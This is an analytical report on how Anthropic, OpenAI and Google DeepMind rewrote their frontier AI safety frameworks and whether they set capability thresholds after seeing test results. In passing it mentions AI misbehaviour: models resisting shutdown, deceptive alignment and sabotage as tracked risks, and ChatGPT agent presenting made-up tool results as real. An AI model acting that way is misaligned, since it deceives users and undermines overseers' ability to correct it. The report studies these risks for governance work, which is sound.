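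Anthropic had defined the capabilities by 31 March. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it enables a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute, which is computing power adjusted for better methods, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A model reaches AI R&D-5 if it causes two years of that growth in one year, which is 35 times 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. Both thresholds are at least as precise as CBRN-3, though people may argue over how to measure them.

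The tests are harder to judge, because outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic defined those for the higher thresholds when it had promised to, before training went past the point at which the ASL-3 tests were triggered. It evidently had some by May 2025, since it ran them on Opus 4. The 2023 policy was specific about its draft test for autonomous abilities, which had five example tasks. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks would trigger ASL-3. The 2025 policies have nothing comparable for CBRN-4. For AI research, Anthropic would accept failure at an easier checkpoint, a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, as enough to rule out both thresholds, but it no longer stated a pass mark. In the company's defence, its 2023 policy had no finished biology tests for ASL-3 either, only a plan to develop them.

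Anthropic expected the CBRN-4 threshold to require the ASL-4 standards, which it had not yet defined and planned to describe in a future update. For AI R&D-5, it required at least security against theft by states and expected to need more, but gave no detailed standard. Its policy keeps thresholds and safeguards separate, so it could consistently rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 before deciding what ASL-4 would contain.

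Anthropic therefore kept the part of the promise about capabilities and may have kept the part about tests. But the broadest wording most naturally requires it to define the safeguards too, and it did not. That wording appears in a passage on defining future levels "and their safety measures", and when Anthropic defined ASL-3 in the same document, it described the safeguards at length. A reader who relies only on the more specific passages could still say that Anthropic never promised to define the safeguards.

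None of this would have stopped the launch under the policy in force on 22 May. That policy required Anthropic to check Opus 4 against the higher thresholds, and Anthropic reported that it had. The change matters more for planning. In 2023 Anthropic expected ASL-4 security to need new research and "multiple years of advance planning", and the promise would have made it start that work at least one level early. Under the 2025 text it must describe the safeguards for a threshold "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before it trains or deploys a model that reaches the threshold. A developer in that position may end up writing the requirements when it already has a model that needs them.

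### The dates that would settle it

The most important unknown is when Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4. Anthropic decided to prepare early some time after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that doesn't show the date, because voluntary preparation created no duty to meet the standard. Under its policy, Anthropic was ideally to finish testing and decide within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed, but it has not published when Opus 4 reached that point.

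Anthropic should have the answer on file, because its policy requires two reports. The Capability Report contains the test findings and goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the determination. The Safeguards Report makes the case that the company's security meets the standard. If the determination came after 14 May, the old footnote never applied to Opus 4, and the remaining question is why Anthropic amended the rule first. If it came earlier, the Safeguards Report should show whether the company had judged its security against version 2.1 or only against version 2.2. If its security fell short of version 2.1, there should also be a plan for temporary measures that the board received before 14 May. If the determination came earlier and Anthropic had neither adequate security nor such a plan, that would largely confirm Greenblatt's suspicion, leaving only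 the question of whether Anthropic had nonetheless acted "promptly".

The board's papers should also show when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed the amendment, and what they knew about Opus 4 at the time. For the ASL-4 dispute, the equivalent evidence would be a plan for the CBRN-4 tests dated before Opus 4 triggered the ASL-3 tests. Anthropic could release all these dates without helping a thief. It has also committed to an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year, and a reviewer with access to the files could confirm the order of events.

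## Whole safety frameworks rewritten between releases

Anthropic's May 2025 amendment changed one footnote, and critics could compare it with one model. Rewriting a whole framework changes many rules and affects every later model, so it is harder to link to a particular test result. Developers also have better reasons for a rewrite than for a single change, because tests and safeguards go out of date quickly.

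A rewritten framework applies a post-hoc criterion to a model if the developer already had that model's results when it settled the new text, and if the old text would have led to a different rating, safeguard or release date. A weaker objection to a rewrite concerns models that nobody has tested yet. If three successive models have scored closer and closer to a threshold, the developer can guess that the fourth will cross it, and removing the threshold before then exempts the fourth model from its requirements. Both objections are hard to check when the developer deletes a whole category of risk, because it usually stops publishing results for that category.

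### OpenAI: a new text the day before o3

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. The next day it launched the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. In their system card, OpenAI (2025) described this as the first launch under the new version.

OpenAI had seen many of the results by then. It had run automated tests throughout the models' training. METR had spent 15 days testing earlier copies, so it must have started by early April. An early version of o3 also powered the research tool described in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which came out seven weeks before the new framework. The Safety Advisory Group either judged o3 within a day of the framework's publication or, more probably, applied an unpublished text. That is not improper, but the publication date therefore cannot show whether OpenAI settled the wording before or after it had the scores.

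These are the main changes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023).

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked, with four levels | Outside the framework | Looser |
| Dangers nobody has yet identified | A continuing search, with its own line on the scorecard | No equivalent | Looser |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | A research topic without thresholds | Looser |
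| Helping an expert create a new biological threat | High for any new threat, Critical for a highly dangerous one | Critical for a highly dangerous one, otherwise no level | Looser |
| Helping novices create a known threat | No dated baseline | Compared with the tools of 2021 | Stricter |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Critical if the model can do it across all software | Critical if it can do it in many hardened, critical systems | Stricter |
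| Surviving and replicating without human help | Critical | A research topic without thresholds | Looser |
| Automating AI research | Critical if the model can do the research alone | Critical if it is a superhuman researcher, or speeds up progress fivefold for several months | Looser |
| Safeguards for a High model | Must bring the risk down to Medium | Must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Vaguer |
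| Evidence for those safeguards | Repeat the ability tests on the protected model | A written report on each safeguard and the remaining risk | Stricter |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing when OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | Looser |
| Rivals' releases | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response | Looser |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's own change log is an incomplete guide to these differences. The log has no entry for the independent audits or the search for unidentified dangers, and OpenAI listed the new provision on rivals as a clarification.

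**Persuasion.** Under the new rules, OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not meet these criteria but did not specify which one it fails. The company said it would instead prohibit the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse after release.

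Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that experts disagreed about the change. An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI found it reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and its harms are less clear-cut than those of a weapon. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, called it a mistake because language models are growing more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a trend of companies downgrading a risk just as their models approach it.

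The difficulty of testing is a weak reason for OpenAI to exclude persuasion, since it had already run persuasion trials on GPT-4o with thousands of people. Its severity criterion is a better reason, because a model as persuasive as a newspaper opinion piece is unlikely to kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But in 2023 OpenAI had defined Critical persuasion as the power to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which could plausibly do that much harm. OpenAI could have kept that level and dropped the lower ones. Mowshowitz thought the only technical ground for the exclusion was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, and objected that people whom a model has persuaded may no longer want a remedy.

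Under the 2023 text, OpenAI could already release a model with High abilities once safeguards had reduced the risk to Medium. Goldman and Kahn therefore overstated the change when they presented the removal of the Low and Medium levels as a new willingness to release "high risk" models. Mowshowitz, who disliked much of the rewrite, agreed that this was "not a functional change". The standard for the safeguards did change. The 2023 text defined Medium for every category, whereas the Safety Advisory Group now decides case by case what "sufficiently minimize" means.

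Outsiders also lost a way to tell when a model was approaching High. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* rated that model Medium for persuasion, weapons and autonomy, and Low for cybersecurity. For o3, OpenAI formally reported only that the model had not reached High. It did add that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but the new scale did not require that warning.

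The new provision allows OpenAI, under certain conditions, to relax its safeguards after a rival releases a comparably dangerous system with weaker safeguards. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Mowshowitz was more sympathetic, because OpenAI would have to admit publicly what it was doing. He also wanted OpenAI to name the rival, and he wanted a trusted third party to compare the two companies' safeguards, because otherwise each could claim that the other was the reckless one.

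A less noticed passage, which may matter more, says that the Safety Advisory Group also weighs "the baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether any model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI did not commit to acknowledging that judgment publicly, so a rival's release could make weaker safeguards acceptable without an announcement. Even the formal provision lets OpenAI change a requirement when it already has its own model's results. If OpenAI ever invokes that provision, the relevant dates will be those of the rival's release, OpenAI's results and the public acknowledgement.

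OpenAI treated o3 differently in one respect, publishing no persuasion rating for it or for o4-mini. A rating would have affected the launch only if o3 had reached High with its safeguards in place. That would have been a large jump, from o3-mini's Medium to the influence of someone who can sway a whole country. This is unlikely, but the published results cannot rule it out.

The autonomy rating is harder to determine. OpenAI's 2023 example of a High rating was a model that could write a substantial pull request (a proposed change to the company's code) that trains a new model. By April 2025, o3 could reproduce 44% of a set of real OpenAI pull requests. But people had written out the changes required for each task, whereas the old definition of High required open-ended, novel work. On a test of replicating published AI research, o3 scored 18%, below o1's 23%. Under the old text, o3 would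 therefore most likely have been rated Medium.

OpenAI's published biology tests for o3 cover known threats and laboratory troubleshooting, so they also leave open whether the model could have helped an expert develop a weak but new threat, which the 2023 framework counted as High. Overall, there is no evidence that the 2023 framework would have delayed o3, and OpenAI could remove most of the doubt by publishing the ratings it would have given under that framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that version 2 is also due for replacement.

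### Google DeepMind: manipulation added

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework, Google DeepMind added a similar risk to its own. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0 on 22 September 2025, with a new Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. The level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours in identified high stakes contexts", according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Google also extended its oversight of models used inside the company. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported another addition, the risk that a model might try to stop people from shutting it down or modifying it.

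Google's decision weakens the argument that persuasion doesn't belong in a framework for severe harms. But Google's threshold is loosely worded, because it doesn't quantify "substantially" and someone has to decide which contexts are high-stakes.

The September revision was Google's second of 2025. The original framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Version 2.0, dated 4 February 2025, added deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. By April 2026 the framework covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones, but autonomy no longer had its own heading.

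| Effect | Google DeepMind's changes since 2024 |
|---|---|
| Stricter | Levels for manipulation, attention to deception and resistance to shutdown, more types of weapon, wider oversight of internal use |
| Looser | Possibly autonomy, depending on how much of it the rules on misaligned models now cover |
| Vaguer | The threshold for manipulation |

No public evidence connects either 2025 revision to the results of a particular model in Gemini, Google's main series. The additions give Google more grounds for holding a model back, so staff are unlikely to have written them to fit a model's results.

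*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the April 2026 version was the only one without a press release. Google instead added an "Updated April 17, 2026" line to the September 2025 announcement. A Gemini release from the months in between is best judged against an archived copy of the framework.

### Anthropic: the end of the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026, was the most far-reaching of the three rewrites. It dropped the company's public commitment not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

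Anthropic now has separate lists of what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It will "strive to advance" the industry-wide list but does not promise to follow it if other developers don't. In the table, SL4 is the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and is meant to stop states from stealing a model.

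| Ability | Closest rule in version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.0 | Recommended for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous |
| Helping expert-backed teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | ASL-4 safeguards, not yet defined | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near SL4 |
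| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | No separate threshold | Report on abilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not commit such sabotage |
| Doing an entry-level AI researcher's job | ASL-3 security and a written case on misalignment | No threshold at this level | No threshold at this level |
| Packing two years of AI progress into one | At least ASL-4 security | Ambitious security research, full logs of AI development, alignment checks, and externally reviewed reports | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and misaligned models |

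Anthropic has not promised to meet the last recommendation, which covers insiders up to and including the chief executive, a far wider group than the employees the company removed from its ASL-3 standard in May 2025.

Two new documents partly replace the old promise. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable and does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic also issues Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it must assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it went ahead. It could in principle report that the industry's risk is unacceptably high and release a model anyway. If it justifies a decision partly by what competitors are doing, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

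Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove it was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company. RAND considers its highest security level "currently not possible". Anthropic pointed out that it could have defined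 ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, and argued that an open restructuring was more honest.

That last argument is somewhat persuasive, because an easy definition of ASL-4, written when one was needed for a model, would clearly have been a post-hoc criterion. But outsiders still lost the protection they thought they had, even though Anthropic was honest about the change.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund wrote the most detailed outside assessment, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, though the views are their own. Their initial impression was negative, but they ended up more favourable. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise to pause and follow through, keep the promise but use an exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

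Anthropic's policy already had an exception for competitors' conduct before 2026. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a provision on rivals six months later. Until 2026, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not match them. It now begins with weaker safeguards for future models, and raises them if others do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective protections when the costs are comparable.

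Williams and Freund also reported Anthropic's argument that expensive safeguards gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. This is a good reason to redesign the policy, and also a reason to look more closely at the cases where Anthropic ruled out a crossing while the incentive existed.

**The critics' case.** Many people had understood the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", but noted that the company had always been able to revise the policy. According to Williams and Freund, others maintain that the commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests, and some trust its new commitments less as a result.

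They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators, and they doubted that a Risk Report admitting high risk would have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would weaken their commitments without copying the new reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances.

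In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it can pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company can. The old text was valuable because it described circumstances in which Anthropic would have to pause.

Anthropic kept all its existing protections, so the rewrite did not loosen the treatment of any model already on sale. The Risk Reports, the new sabotage category and the duty to report on some internal models are stricter than before. The policy is looser for future models in its promise to pause, its security against states, its threshold for models that can do a junior researcher's job, and its coverage of radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic removed without explanation. The policy is also vaguer, because Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which tests or safeguards would be enough. It recommends a "strong argument" instead, and acknowledges that developers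 may disagree widely about what counts as one. Somebody has to judge that argument after the results are in, so much of the criterion is now, by design, decided after testing.

Critics' strongest evidence on timing is the removal of AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that could do a junior researcher's job. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but warned that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". Fourteen days later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the threshold. The change did not affect Opus 4.6, which had already been assessed under the old policy, but it would affect the first later model that Anthropic could not confidently place below the threshold. For such a model, version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risks from misalignment. Under version 3.0 Anthropic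 covers similar ground in its Risk Reports, as it had already done voluntarily for Opus 4.6, but a model reaching AI R&D-4 no longer triggers a requirement to make that case.

This fits the weaker form of the charge. Anthropic knew from one model's results that the next might cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, and it removed the threshold first. Its reasons for rewriting the framework go beyond this one threshold, and a rewrite of that size must have been under way well before 10 February. Outsiders would need to know when Anthropic decided to drop the threshold, and what its staff expected of the next model at that time, to settle the matter.

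On 26 May 2026 Anthropic changed the policy's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", and it dates version 3.4 to 8 July. The policy had by then gone through five versions in less than five months, so a critic of any 2026 Claude release first has to establish which version applied before asking whether Anthropic followed it.

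## Stronger safeguards when a threshold cannot be ruled out

Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI applied stronger safeguards to several models that they could not confidently place above or below a threshold. Three of these releases, Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, were the first of their kind. A developer can be accused of fitting its criteria to the results even when it adds protections because of doubt, since it has to decide how much doubt is enough and may do so after seeing the scores.

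### What passing a test shows

Most tests for dangerous abilities can show that a model is below a threshold but cannot confirm that it has crossed one. Anthropic called these "rule-out" evaluations in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The developer picks a task that any model above the threshold should be able to do. If a model fails, it is below the threshold, provided that the developer got the best performance out of it and every model above the threshold really can do the task. A model that passes may be dangerous, or it may have that one skill and lack others that matter.

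Anthropic also runs a smaller number of "rule-in" evaluations, which can show that a model has crossed a threshold. They have higher pass marks and usually need human participants, so they are slower and harder to run.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is above a threshold, and has a test that every model above the threshold passes, as do 30% of models below it. If the new model fails, the chance falls to zero. If it passes, the chance rises to about 27% (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3)). As models improve, more of those below the threshold will pass. Once 90% of them do, a pass raises the chance only from 10% to 11%. The developer could truthfully say "We cannot rule it out" after either pass, whether the chance was 27% or 11%.

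A developer makes a precautionary designation when the evidence cannot rule out that a model has met a threshold. The developer can withdraw this designation more easily than a finding that the model has met the threshold. Anthropic, for example, reserved the right to remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Whether a designation is precautionary can also affect which other duties apply, as in the dispute over misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

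Company leaders sometimes blur the difference between reaching a threshold and being unable to rule it out. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that OpenAI said in its launch post for GPT-5.3-Codex that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. On the same day, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that it was the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

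### Claude Opus 4: 2.53 against a bound of 2.8

Anthropic's most direct evidence on Opus 4 came from an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had such a trial.

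| Group | Average score | Multiple of the control score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

All the participants made critical errors. Anthropic's threat analysis had suggested that a multiple of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was inside the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was sensible with groups this small, because if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the multiple for Opus 4 would have been about 2.9.

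The upper bound of 5 was of little use in this trial because the control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone else would have given a multiple of only 4. Anthropic had derived the bound for a "real-world" trial and applied it to written plans as a cautious substitute.

Anthropic published both bounds in its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three months before it launched Opus 4 and very probably before it ran the Opus 4 trial. In that card it described only one criterion as "pre-registered", an average score of 80% in the group using the model. It attributed the two bounds to "further threat analysis", so it may have chosen them after seeing the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

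Deloitte updated its grading rubric after February, while the bounds stayed the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's multiple, which Anthropic had put at about 2.1 in February, was 1.53 under the new rubric, so a bound of 2.8 had become easier to stay below. If the new rubric lowered every multiple in the same proportion, Opus 4 would have scored about 3.5 under the old one, well over the bound, and Sonnet 4 about 2.3, still under it. This conversion is crude, but it supports Anthropic's decision to treat the two models differently.

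The virology results are more awkward for Anthropic. In the two tests, the model works alone through the steps of acquiring and designing a virus. A score below 50% rules out ASL-3, a score above 80% rules it in, and a score in between requires more evaluation. Anthropic had published the same cutoffs in February, when it had only one such test.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 83% | 72% |
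| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 63.5% |

"Cannot rule out" was a fair summary of Opus 4's mixed results. The model exceeded the rule-in mark on one task, though Anthropic wrote only that the model's results increased the "level of concern". Anthropic also reported that some outside testers had found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. But on 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat experts on 17, far short of Anthropic's threshold of 27, and Deloitte's experts found that it still made critical errors.

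Sonnet 4 is the harder case, because Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-3 and released the model under ASL-2. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4 scored below the rule-in mark on the virology tasks, but the relevant mark for clearing a model was 50%, which Sonnet 4 exceeded on both tasks. A score between the two marks requires further evaluation. The uplift trial can count as that, as can the assessment by Deloitte experts, who rated Sonnet 4 about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable. Anthropic planned more testing and did not expect it to change the decision.

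### ChatGPT agent: small gains that add up

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out long tasks for a user, in July 2025. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that it was the first release the company treated as High for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But it argued that earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that several seemingly minor gains could together push a model over the threshold.

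The test results were mixed.

| Test | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | OpenAI's best score so far, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Virology troubleshooting | No better than earlier models, all of which beat the human average of 40% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
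| Ten hard questions that depend on searching the literature | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |
| Designing DNA fragments | Perfect in nearly every run |
| Planning how to obtain a pathogen despite controls | Partial success, past an error that had stopped most earlier models |
| Using a biological design tool | Failed to run the tool and presented made-up results as real |

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the last four tests. The literature questions produced the clearest numerical gain over o3, but SecureBio had deliberately chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong and that suited a model able to search the web. These ten questions therefore exaggerate the overall difference between the models, though they do show that the new abilities are real.

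OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that would not refuse. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers from other fields with laboratory experience the most. They thought beginners would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months. OpenAI's High threshold is about novices, so the experts' firmest conclusions concerned people more skilled than the threshold covers. However, they also warned that the real threat was a resourceful, persistent novice.

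OpenAI compared ChatGPT agent with experts on several tests but did not state which scores would indicate High capability or how many small gains would together cross that threshold. Its published results therefore don't show why ChatGPT agent needed the High safeguards and o3, released three months earlier, did not.

The question also remained unresolved. In August 2025 OpenAI used almost the same words about GPT-5, and in February 2026 it was still "treating" new models as High in biology. By November 2025 it had published one numerical reference point, the 80th-percentile expert's score of 36.4% on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, but by then the High safeguards were already standard for its recent models.

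### GPT-5.3-Codex: three canary tests

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI designated High for cybersecurity. A model qualifies as High if it removes existing obstacles to cyberattacks at scale. It could do so by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice.

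OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that caused severe harm in either of these ways and concluded that each had required three skills. It chose a test for each skill and set "canary" thresholds, which are pass marks that serve as early warnings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports the results.

| Test | Skill | What the model has to do | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
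| Professional capture-the-flag | Finding and exploiting flaws | Break into a prepared system and recover a hidden piece of text | Level with its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex | Isolated puzzles with pre-scripted solutions |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency | Exploit real flaws in web applications without seeing the source code | 90%, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex | Web applications only |
| Cyber Range | Complete attacks | Carry out a multi-step operation in a simulated network | 12 of 15 scenarios, against 8 | No hardened targets, and less clutter than a real network |

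Because of these limitations, OpenAI called excelling on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. Falling short on any of them rules out High, but a model that passes all three might still fail against a company whose staff monitor and defend the network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, and OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out High.

Outside testing gives some reason to doubt that the model was High. Irregular, a security company, tested the model on a set of multi-stage attacks with realistic constraints, and the model solved none of them. In Irregular's tests of finding and exploiting flaws, it succeeded 72% of the time, slightly below GPT-5.2-Codex's 75%. If OpenAI had counted the multi-stage attacks among its necessary tests, it would have ruled High out, so the choice of tests can matter as much as the pass marks.

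OpenAI appears to have classified the two models differently because of their CVE-Bench scores. In December 2025 it had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model was not consistent enough, and CVE-Bench measures consistency. If the pass mark stayed the same, it is above 87% and no higher than 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so a difference of three percentage points is about three more successes in 102 attempts. That is a small margin for applying different safeguards, though any pass mark will produce cases like this.

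Cyber Range scores are hard to compare over time because OpenAI keeps adding scenarios. In December, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 9 of 11 scenarios, or 82%. In February, OpenAI added four scenarios, and the same model's score fell to 60%. The newer GPT-5.3-Codex scored 80% on the longer list, slightly below the older model's December score, although it passed 10 of the original 11. A 75% pass mark, for example, would have been much stricter in February than in December.

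If a model must pass a test to count as reaching a threshold, a harder version makes it easier to rule the model out, even though a harder test may seem more rigorous. OpenAI has good reason to add scenarios, because the old ones no longer separate its best models, but it should also explain what happened to the pass mark. In this case, the added difficulty did not prevent the designation.

### Who decides how much doubt is enough

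A developer that can always answer "we cannot rule it out" never has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. By the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's biological designation had been in place for almost seven months without a finding either way. A developer can also influence when it makes the designation. OpenAI had spent more than a year developing its biological safeguards and months developing those for cyberattacks, and in both areas it made the designation when the safeguards were ready. The record would look the same whether a company had prepared in good time or delayed the designation until it was convenient.

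Outsiders also have trouble checking what safeguards the High designation leads to. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* calls OpenAI's security standard for High models vague and says a claim to have met it is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

The developers reply that waiting for certainty would be worse. Anthropic has found that as models approach a threshold, it takes longer to determine whether they have crossed it. A company that needed proof before adding safeguards would have to hold the model back until it knew, or release it without them. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in Fortune (2025), could not say for sure that ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive protections. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats,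 recommends OpenAI's decision to include them as an example for other developers.

This reply is convincing but limited. Unnecessary safeguards block some legitimate questions and use computing power, but missing safeguards could contribute to mass deaths. Even a modest chance that a model is above the threshold therefore justifies the safeguards.

Anthropic adds that its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" and apply a higher standard even when it is not sure a model needs it. It started early because it wanted the protections in place before they became compulsory and expected to improve them with use. But once Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, the same policy required the higher standard.

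Requiring stronger safeguards when a developer cannot rule out a threshold is a better answer to the critics than permitting them, because it gives the developer less freedom to choose when to escalate. The developer still judges what "sufficiently far" means. OpenAI has more discretion under the "can provide" wording of its biological threshold. Its later "cannot rule out" notice for GPT-6 Astra raised the same issue at the Critical level.

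The developers' case justifies adding safeguards under doubt, but it doesn't explain why they added them for one model and not for the one before. Critics would therefore do better to examine the last model released without the stronger safeguards. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5.2-Codex was that a consistent pattern of even occasional mistakes is incompatible with large-scale attacks. This is debatable, because although failed attempts can alert defenders, as OpenAI points out, a criminal who succeeds against 87% of easy targets may not care much about the rest.

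### Which marks were public in advance

An outsider can check both sides by asking whether each indicator had a number and whether that number was public before the developer tested the model. The exact test dates are unknown, so the table uses publication dates.

| Release | Indicator | Numerical pass mark | Public in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Uplift trial | 2.8 and 5 times the control score | Yes, February 2025 |
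| Claude Opus 4 | Virology tasks | 50% and 80% | Yes, for the one task that existed in February 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Expert testing | None, by design | Method only |
| ChatGPT agent | Biology tests and expert ratings | Expert scores for comparison, but no mark for High | No |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Three canary tests | Not published | Tests and rule only, November 2025 |

The objection is weakest for Opus 4. Anyone with the February card could see that 2.53 was within the stated range and that Anthropic had been more cautious than its own bound required. The same published figures also let readers see the weak point in its reasoning about Sonnet 4. Outsiders still cannot check everything, because Anthropic keeps some of its thresholds for weapons tests secret and has published no rule for combining results that disagree.

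OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) set out the logic of the canary tests for GPT-5.3-Codex 79 days before that model's launch, including the three skills, the three tests and the phrase "necessary but not sufficient". OpenAI also predicted there that its models would reach High in the near future, and in December it said it was already evaluating each new model as though it could reach High. The problem is that OpenAI did not publish the pass marks, so nobody outside the company can check that 87% was a fail before OpenAI knew that the next model would get 90%. This secrecy is hard to justify, since a percentage on a public test of web applications would not help an attacker.

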